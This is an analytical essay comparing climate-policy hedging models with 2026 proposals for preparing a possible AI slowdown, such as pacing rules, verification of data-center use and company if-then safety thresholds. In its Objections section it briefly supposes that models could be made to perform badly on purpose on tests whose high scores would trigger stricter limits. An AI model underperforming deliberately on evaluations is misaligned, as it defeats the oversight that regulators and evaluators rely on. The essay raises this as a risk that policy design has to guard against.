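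The best cut under uncertainty lies between zero and the cut that would be best if the need were certain. Parson and Karwat report the same pattern in studies with many different models. But the hedge can be much larger than a proportional response to the odds. In the third row, a 10 percent chance of needing the cut justifies 36 percent of the effort that would be justified if the need were certain. Yohe's *Exercises in hedging against extreme consequences* reports a similar result in a fuller model, where even a small chance of high climate sensitivity combined with high damages raised the near-term carbon tax disproportionately.

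### Greenhouse insurance and the value of knowing sooner

The economists Alan Manne and Richard Richels pioneered this method for climate policy in their 1992 book *Buying Greenhouse Insurance*. As Ha-Duong describes their design, the planner had to prepare without knowing what the emissions limit would be. There was a 60 percent chance that no limit would be necessary, and two possible cuts from the 1990 level had probabilities of 16 and 24 percent.

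Ha-Duong objects that this design mixes two effects. A 40 percent chance of a limit also makes the average target stricter, so a planner who ignored the uncertainty and prepared for the average would cut emissions too. To isolate the effect of hedging, a study has to compare the uncertain target with a known target equal to its average.

Hammitt, Lempert and Schlesinger (1992), in *A sequential-decision strategy for abating climate change*, examined what a decade of moderate policy would cost. From 1992 to 2002, a planner makes either moderate emissions cuts through energy conservation or aggressive cuts that also include fuel switching, then stays within a warming limit as cheaply as possible. With a climate sensitivity of 2.5°C, the aggressive start was cheaper only if the limit was below 2.1°C, but with a sensitivity of 4.5°C, it was cheaper for any limit below 2.9°C.

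In 2015 governments agreed to hold warming well below 2°C, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change now puts its best estimate of climate sensitivity at 3°C. With those values, the calculation suggests that the aggressive start would probably have been cheaper. That doesn't make the moderate start a mistake in 1992, when a looser limit was plausible, but it shows that the choice depended on assumptions about the limit and climate sensitivity.

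In the 1996 version of *What is the Value of Scientific Knowledge?*, Nordhaus and Popp estimated that resolving uncertainty about climate change sooner was worth $1.5 billion to $2 billion for each year gained. About 75 percent of the value of better knowledge came from learning how much damage warming would do and how much it would cost to reduce emissions. Research on how strongly the planet warms would therefore have been worth less than research on the damage from warming. For AI, this suggests that governments should study the likely harm and the cost of a slowdown as well as the systems themselves.

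### When the economy is slow to change

In the invented example, a higher cost of catching up raised the best early cut. Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade (1997), in *Influence of socioeconomic inertia and uncertainty on optimal CO2-emission abatement*, tested this with a model that gives the energy system a characteristic time D. The yearly cost of cutting emissions is proportional to

x² + D²A²,

where x is the share of emissions cut and A is how much that share rises in a year. If D is 50 years, raising the cut by one percentage point in a year costs as much that year as maintaining a 50 percent cut. If D is 20 years, it costs only as much as maintaining a 20 percent cut.

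Existing models implied a D of about 20 years, a reasonable average for cars, appliances and power stations. Ha-Duong and colleagues considered this too short because buildings and roads last much longer, and new energy sources had taken about 50 years to grow from 1 percent to half of their ultimate potential.

Their planner has to keep carbon dioxide below a ceiling of 450, 550 or 650 parts per million, each equally likely, and learns in 2020 which one applies. The table gives the best cut in 2020 emissions relative to no policy. The table also includes the comparison with a known average that Ha-Duong found missing from the earlier work.

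| D | Discount rate | Ceiling known to be 550 | Ceiling uncertain, average 550 | Ceiling known to be 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 5% | 3% | 9% | 19% |
| 20 years | 3% | 5% | 12% | 23% |
| 50 years | 5% | 4% | 11% | 20% |
| 50 years | 3% | 7% | 14% | 24% |

Cuts should be two to three times as large when the ceiling is uncertain as when it is known to equal the average of the possible values, because cutting too late for a strict ceiling costs more than cutting too early for a loose one. If the ceiling is 450, starting in 2020 instead of 1997 adds 25 to 32 percent to the total cost when D is 20 years, and about 70 percent when D is 50. If the ceiling is 550, the delay adds at most 10 percent.

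The harm from delay thus depends on how much time is left compared with how long the system takes to change. For instance, if a country needed five years to train AI inspectors and secure its data centers, a three-year delay would matter little if dangerous AI systems were thirty years away, but could leave the country unprepared if they were six years away.

The model probably overstates the case for early cuts in one respect, because its ceilings are absolute. When the ceiling is 450 parts per million, the planner must stay within it whatever the cost, whereas a real government could exceed it slightly and accept some extra damage. Using a simpler model that includes damages and offers only two near-term policies, Ha-Duong still found that the option value of early cuts was significant, at about half their opportunity cost. In most cases, the risk of irreversible warming mattered more than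 the risk of wasted investment.

Hedging can be inexpensive at first. In 2004 Gary Yohe, Natalia Andronova and Michael Schlesinger looked for the carbon tax that would minimize costs if it began in 2005 and governments adjusted their policy 30 years later. The University of Illinois reports that the best tax started at $10 per ton of carbon and rose to $33 (about $2.70 to $9 per ton of carbon dioxide). Doing nothing for those 30 years could have made it impossible to limit warming to 3°C if climate sensitivity was above 6°C. Scientists now consider a sensitivity that high unlikely, which weakens this argument for acting early.

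### When learning makes no difference to the first step

None of these results shows that the prospect of learning is what justifies early action. Webster tested that separately, using a model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to compare planners who will learn with planners who will not. In the model, industrialized countries limit the growth of their emissions in 2010–2019, then choose again for the rest of the century. Between the two decisions, they may learn how sensitive the climate is, how quickly the ocean absorbs heat and carbon, and how much damage warming does.

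Learning made a large difference to the second choice. It gave the countries an 80 percent chance of setting looser limits than they would have without it, and a 14 percent chance of setting tighter ones. But the best policy for the first decade was to set no limits, with or without learning. Webster found a difference in that decade only by assuming an 85 percent chance of high climate sensitivity, an 85 percent chance of slow ocean uptake and at least a 95 percent chance of high damages.

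This fits Webster's general argument, because in this model emissions in the first decade hardly changed what a further cut would cost or achieve later. But when Webster assumed that early limits would speed up the development of cleaner technology, the prospect of learning favoured stricter limits in the first decade if expected damages were moderate, and looser ones if they were high. In the moderate case, the worst surprise would be to discover that damages were high after cutting too little, whereas for people who already expected high damages, the main surprise would be that early cuts were unnecessary.

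Webster concluded that models without such connections could not show whether learning should affect policy today. In Webster's view, disagreements about acting now are mostly about the likely damage and the cost of preventing it, not about how much people will learn.

### Tipping points and the price of risk

Lempert, Schlesinger and Hammitt's *The impact of potential abrupt climate changes on near-term policy choices* repeated the comparison of moderate and aggressive starts for 1992–2002, this time with abrupt changes in the climate. These changes made the long-run response more expensive but mostly had little effect on which start was better.

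Derek Lemoine and Christian Traeger reached a different result in *Watch Your Step* (2014), where policy affects the chance of crossing a threshold. Beyond some unknown temperature, the climate changes permanently, for example because warming feedbacks strengthen or natural carbon sinks weaken. The planner learns about the threshold by approaching it, since each new temperature that causes no shift must be safe.

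Suppose a climate tipping point is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1°C and 4°C of warming. Warming from 1.0°C to 1.1°C then has a 3.3 percent chance of crossing it. If the world reaches 2°C without crossing it, the next tenth of a degree has a 5 percent chance, because the tipping point must now lie between 2°C and 4°C. In Lemoine and Traeger's simulations, possible tipping points raised the optimal carbon tax by a growing amount over time and lowered peak warming by up to 0.5°C.

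The planner in that model learns from observation instead of waiting for a set date. Hwang notes that the model still assumes observations are free, whereas real learning requires investment and can go faster if people spend more on monitoring and research. Policy therefore also partly determines when learning happens.

How much people dislike risk can also change the timing of emissions cuts. *Declining CO2 price paths* (2019), by Kent Daniel, Robert Litterman and Gernot Wagner, treats these cuts as a financial asset that pays most when the climate turns out badly. According to Columbia Business School, Daniel and colleagues measured people's dislike of risk by comparing stock and bond returns. Bonds earn only about a quarter as much as stocks in an average year, but people still buy them for protection in a crash. People who accept a much lower return for safety should also be willing to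 pay a high price to avoid the worst climate outcomes.

Standard models usually recommend a carbon price that starts low and rises. Daniel and colleagues found that the price should start high and can then be expected to fall as people learn more, as insurance against climate damage becomes less valuable, and as technology makes emissions cuts cheaper. In their main case, delaying the carbon price by one year caused a loss equivalent to more than 2 percent of annual consumption, and the loss grew roughly with the square of the delay. The size of these effects depends on whether investors' fear of a crash is a good guide to how a society should treat dangers to later generations, which is far from obvious.

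In *Negative emissions to mitigate Earth system risks*, Gasser, Rezai and colleagues (2026) joined DICE to a newer climate model and calculated policy under two extremes of learning. In one, the planner knows at once which of 600 equally likely versions of the climate is true. In the other, the planner never learns and needs a single policy for all 600. When the planner weighed damages against the cost of cuts, the single policy had a 2030 carbon price of $425 per ton of carbon dioxide, higher than the best price in more than 99 percent of the individual versions. A hedge can therefore be almost as strict as the strictest of the individual policies when the worst cases do disproportionate damage.

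They also calculated how much never learning would raise the 2030 carbon price if governments wanted to meet a fixed environmental goal.

| Goal | Required confidence | Increase in the 2030 carbon price |
|---|---|---|
| Limit ocean acidification | 95% | 4% |
| Keep warming below 2°C | 50% | 8% |
| Keep warming below 1.5°C | 50% | 64% |
| Keep permafrost carbon thaw below 30% | 66% | 138% |

The increase was larger for strict goals, poorly understood processes and irreversible changes. It was small for the speed of sea level rise, which is very uncertain but reversible. Gasser and colleagues left out several tipping points and expect that adding them would raise the price of precaution further.

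### The assumed date of knowledge

In most hedging studies, the researchers choose the date when the planner will learn the truth, and the results can depend heavily on that date. In the model of slow-changing capital, with D at 50 years and a discount rate of 3 percent, the best cut in 2020 is 14 percent if the planner learns the ceiling that year. If the planner learns it in 2035, the best cut in 2020 rises to 21 percent, close to the 24 percent that would be best if the strictest ceiling were certain. The 15-year delay affects the result more than any of the changes in inertia or discounting that Ha-Duong and colleagues tested. Without cuts, the world would pass the strictest ceiling, 450 parts per million, around 2030, so a planner who learns in 2035 has to stay under it until then.

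Yohe and colleagues wrote in *Fixing global carbon emissions* that such assumptions about how and when people will learn are arbitrary. Gasser and colleagues give the same objection as a reason for leaving learning out. They argue that learning would have to be very fast to make much difference to the carbon price in 2030, though it would change later policy.

In both Webster's model and the main version of Ha-Duong and colleagues' model, the uncertainty ends in 2020. By that year governments had settled on a temperature goal, but nobody knew the exact climate sensitivity or how much damage warming would do, so a planner who had postponed cuts until full knowledge arrived would still be waiting.

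Modellers chose a single date for learning partly because gradual learning was hard to compute, but this is becoming easier. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (Scheidegger, 2026) teaches graduate students to solve climate models with neural networks, including models in which planners gradually learn about climate sensitivity. *Adaptive mitigation strategies* (Marangoni, 2021) considers policies that respond to new information instead of following a schedule fixed for a century. Both approaches still require modellers to assume what there is to learn.

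Some hedges depend less on the date. Lempert and Hammitt (1993) argued in *Global warming, let's take this decade to prepare* that the most important early steps were research on cleaner technology, institutional reform and technical aid to developing countries, rather than emissions targets. In the invented example, such work would lower k, the cost of catching up. If the chance of needing the cut is 10 percent, lowering k from 4 to 1 reduces the expected cost from 28.6 to 9.1. That saving of 19.5, before paying for the work itself, is almost as much as the 20.6 the government would save by knowing the truth at once.

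## Preparatory measures that keep a later AI slowdown possible

In the climate models, research and institutional reform made later emissions cuts cheaper. In 2026 several groups proposed preparing for an AI slowdown in a similar way, without starting one yet. These preparations are meant to create what economists call a real option on a later slowdown. Judging such an option requires knowing what it costs now, what would trigger its use, who could use it, how long using it would take and when it expires.

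Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 20 percent chance that AI development will need a slowdown. The slowdown costs 20 and, if it comes in time, prevents a loss of 100. If a government waits for clear evidence without preparing, it acts in time in 20 percent of the cases that need a slowdown. If it prepares while it waits, it acts in time in 70 percent of them. In all other cases, it does not slow AI down.

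| Course of action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Never slow down | 20 |
| Slow down at once | 20 |
| Wait for evidence, unprepared | 16.8 |
| Wait for evidence, prepared | 8.8, plus the cost of preparing |

Preparation is worth up to 8 here because it lets the government act in time more often. If it raised the share of timely responses only from 20 to 30 percent, it would be worth 1.6.

### What the proposals would buy

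The shortest proposal is the *Pacing the Frontier* statement of 28 July 2026. Its signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, but they do not ask any company to slow down now. They are most worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. A week later, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had signed, according to the Office of Josh Gottheimer's *STATEMENT* (2026) supporting them. Anthropic had taken a similar position in June, when it wrote that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" (quoted in Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown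 in advanced AI development*, 2026).

The statement doesn't specify a trigger, a cost or a date. That vagueness probably helped people from rival companies agree on it, but it leaves others to work out most of the details.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, focus on what governments would need. They assume that AI as important as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, that its military uses will make some government oversight inevitable, and that building competent institutions takes years. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy rules for now but quickly gain the ability to write and enforce good ones, through reporting rules, whistleblower protections, many more technical staff and better security at AI companies.

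Such measures can place very little burden on companies. Winter and Bullock calculate that a reporting rule the US government proposed and later abandoned would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. Their own programme would mainly cost public money, and they would spend almost unlimited amounts of it. They think even a 5 percent chance of some good effect would justify the expense a thousand times over. That goes too far, because a 5 percent chance of a tiny improvement may be worth very little.

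Winter and Bullock are more convincing on how options expire. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, having apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind it. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models a law covers, because an agency can update a definition much faster than a legislature can.

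IFP offers a more detailed plan, with 23 measures and five criteria for choosing them. A measure should target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and barely slow the spread of existing AI. It should be cheap or useful even if the danger proves small, and not put careful companies and countries at a disadvantage. It should not create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

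One measure would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, at least $84 million a year, about what Anthropic's contract with SpaceX costs every two days. Other measures would pay for verification technology, which lets rivals check how a data center uses its chips without seeing company secrets. A meter could record a data center's power use, which can help show whether it is training a model or running one because the two produce different patterns. An inspector could also rerun a small sample of the work to see whether the results match. IFP estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on such methods. Without these methods, it warns, countries could enforce an agreement only through intrusive inspections or by shutting down data centers.

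In IFP's version of pacing, the government would encourage companies to move staff and computing power out of automated AI research and into products or safety work once AI crossed a risk threshold. IFP gives the example of an AI system that finds an efficient way to break widely used encryption, but wants CAISI to develop the actual thresholds.

IFP also recommends stricter controls on chip exports, which it thinks could help extend the American lead over China from about eight months to more than two years. That would give the United States more time for a slowdown of its own. It might also make China less willing to join the cooperation IFP recommends elsewhere in the plan.

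### Designs for slowing down

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes four rules that the US government could use once it decided to act. The simplest is a temporary pause in which companies may use their computing power only to run existing models for outside customers. The government could impose this with almost no preparation.

A longer-lasting rule would divide up the computing power, for example by requiring companies to use at least 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. Regulators would find it hard to tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish most of the code and all the results from the 25 percent. A company that used this share for capability research would pay the whole cost and give the benefits to its competitors.

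Alternatively, the government could require companies to wait at least nine months after a model finishes training before using it in their research. People who doubt that AI will greatly speed up AI research can accept this rule more easily, because if they are right, it will not slow progress much.

The most ambitious design is a limit on risk. Outside assessors with access to each company would estimate the chance that its work leads to an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum. This would reward a company for using safer methods as well as for slowing down. The AI Futures Project gives 1 percent a month as an example of a limit, and admits that this is enormous. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the chance of a catastrophe would be 42 percent.

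The AI Futures Project would begin strict pacing at a milestone it calls Automated Coder, when a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI. The team's median forecasts for this milestone range from 2027 to 2030. Its members disagree about whether to start strict pacing today, but all want trials now, especially of a rule that reserves 5 to 20 percent of computing power for safety.

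They expect a slowdown in the United States alone to last about a year before China catches up. For a longer slowdown, they propose an agreement between the two countries. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, such an agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The economy would still roughly double every year during the delay, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

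If the agreement broke down, the unused computing power built up during the slowdown could be dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that how much this matters depends on the risk without an agreement. Someone who thinks catastrophe is 99 percent likely anyway has little to lose, but someone who puts it at 10 percent, and expects a shortage of computing power to keep progress gradual, could find that the failed agreement had created the explosive race it was supposed to prevent. The AI Futures Project would respond to this danger by letting each country destroy the other's computing power if it is willing to lose its own. Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan explains how to monitor and deter the two sides but contains no real decision procedures.

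The table compares some of these options with the safety policies that AI companies write for themselves. The times are rough estimates.

| Option | Cost now | Trigger | Who can use it | Time to take effect | Expires when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rules | A few reports a year | None needed | Regulators | Months after a law passes | Definitions go out of date |
| Company safety policy | Testing and security | Capability threshold | The company | Days | The company revises it |
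| US pause | Almost nothing | Automated Coder | US government, perhaps with Congress | Days to weeks | China catches up, after about a year |
| US risk limit | Training and placing assessors | Automated Coder | US government, perhaps with Congress | Months or more | China catches up, after about a year |
| US–China agreement | Verification research and diplomacy | Not settled | Both governments | Possibly years | Either side withdraws |

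### If-then commitments and who judges the "if"

Companies have the most experience with triggers. Under an if-then commitment, a company promises not to go further without certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment and eight give conditions for halting development.

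OpenAI's policy has two risk levels. A model is "High" risk if, for example, it gives real help to a novice trying to make a known biological weapon. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards before releasing it. A model is "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new kind of biological threat, and OpenAI then needs safeguards even while developing it.

The strongest promises have not lasted well. Anthropic's policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to pausing development if its safety measures fell behind. The company removed this pledge in February 2026. One executive, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, said it made no sense to make such promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect less than five months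 later, provides for risk reports and outside reviews of them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many people who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

Anthropic's explanation is what the models of racing would predict. There are also good reasons to revise a policy. Amodei says that with a fixed list of requirements, the ones that hardly matter can take up 95 percent of the effort while the list misses some of the biggest risks. But a company that can easily correct its policy can also easily weaken it.

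Even when a trigger stays in place, people may disagree about whether a company has reached it. After the Hugging Face break-in, several outside experts told Fortune that OpenAI might have crossed its own "Critical" threshold. Nolan reported in late July that OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. The company paused some of its training, but outsiders could not tell whether its policy required the pause.

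In an essay of June 2026, Amodei argued that transparency laws were no longer enough because "now the risks are clearly here". His main example was the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed laws might well have missed the worst of them. Anthropic had therefore supported transparency laws, which would produce the evidence for more precise ones. Amodei now proposed compulsory outside tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research that could make the others worse.

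This was a reasonable response to new evidence, but nobody had agreed beforehand what evidence would be enough, so anyone who thought the moment had come a year earlier, or had still not come, had no standard to appeal to. Amodei also expects that AI may one day need much stricter rules, when it resembles nuclear material that could be made into a weapon more than it resembles an aircraft, but that comparison is too vague to serve as a trigger.

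### Climate hedges and their AI counterparts

Monitoring is the climate hedge with the closest AI counterpart. Company reports and outside evaluators can show how AI is changing, much as temperature records do for the climate, and they cost little compared with the policies they inform. But anyone can measure the temperature, while AI companies hold most of the evidence about unreleased models, so governments need legal powers to get it.

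Research into cleaner energy makes later emissions cuts cheaper, and research into AI safety and verification could likewise make a later AI slowdown easier. Unlike clean energy research, however, AI safety research can also worsen the problem it is meant to address, because a better understanding of AI models can help companies build more powerful ones. The AI Futures Project's publication rule would reduce this risk, but a company might keep its most advanced methods out of experiments that it had to publish, which would make the safety research less relevant to its newest models.

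The proposed 5 to 20 percent minimum for safety research resembles a modest early limit on emissions. If a company's computing power doubles every year and it takes the 20 percent evenly from all its other work, it will reach any given level of computing for capability research about four months later than it otherwise would. A 5 percent minimum would delay it by about one month. Cutting emissions keeps much of the avoided carbon dioxide out of the atmosphere for centuries, even if people learn nothing in the meantime, but a four-month delay in AI reduces the danger only if people use the time or the extra safety research well.

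The comparison with climate policy fails most clearly for long-lived equipment. Climate planners try not to build coal plants that they may have to close early. A data center is more flexible, because its owner can stop training new models and use the same chips to run existing models for customers. IFP wants the United States to build data centers and power supplies faster, to protect the country's lead in AI. Still, companies with large fixed payments for computing have a reason to oppose a slowdown. Publishing a model's weights is the AI decision most like building a coal plant, but it is harder to reverse because the developer can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

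### Objections

Preparation may become a substitute for action. A government that has funded an institute and ordered some reports can tell voters that it has dealt with the problem. In the example, when the chance of needing a slowdown is 20 percent, waiting with good preparation is much better than slowing down at once. Above about 45 percent, slowing down at once is better, even if preparation is free. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for acting at once and proposes delaying superintelligence, potentially for decades.

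Winter and Bullock reply that such a treaty has no realistic chance in the near future, so even its supporters should back preparation. That is a good reason to support preparation while still asking for stricter measures. The agreement's own plan also builds up in stages, so it needs some preparation too.

People may not notice in time that a trigger has been met. The AI Futures Project warns that by the time everyone agrees AI has reached Automated Coder, it may already have passed more dangerous milestones. Companies might also deliberately make their models perform badly on tests where high scores would lead to stricter limits. Governments can partly protect themselves by using several triggers and setting a date for a decision if none is met. Agreeing on thresholds early also has a political advantage. IFP notes that much of the dispute about pacing comes from different predictions about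 how far automated research will go, so a sceptic who thinks AI will never cross a threshold gives up little by agreeing to act if it does.

Rule-making may take too long, which is the best argument for passing a conditional law before anyone needs to use it. If the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling about every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported in November 2026, it will grow about a hundredfold during two years of legislation. Congress had still not passed the Kill Switch Act months after the Hugging Face break-in. Governments can also act quickly under existing powers. In the summer of 2026 the US government used export controls to keep two Anthropic models off the market for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of another model.

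Those episodes also show why people worry about misuse. Nolan describes the restrictions as having few rules and little transparency. Winter and Bullock leave stronger emergency powers out of their plan, citing the US government's attempts to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. They add that in a real emergency, a government might need the same powers it was abusing. A rule about computing power is harder to abuse than an assessor's estimate of risk, because it applies equally to every frontier company and cheating is fairly easy to prove. The estimate is a better guide to the danger, but a government could more easily use it against a company it disliked.

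A slowdown also delays medicines and economic growth, and people die as a result. Preparation itself causes little of this harm. Most of the slowdown designs would let companies keep selling their existing models, but patients would have to wait for any cures that only future models could find. If the harm from a slowdown in the example is 60 instead of 20, preparation is worth 4 instead of 8. It still has some value because a government that has prepared for a slowdown does not have to start one.

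That reply assumes the government uses its new power only when it should. Suppose preparation also creates a 10 percent chance of a slowdown in cases that do not need one. If a slowdown costs 20, this reduces the value of preparation only from 8 to 6.4. If it costs 60, the unnecessary slowdowns have an expected cost of 4.8, which is more than the 4 that preparation would otherwise be worth. People who think delay is very costly therefore have good reason to insist on strict limits on who can order a slowdown, and may reasonably reject a plan without them.
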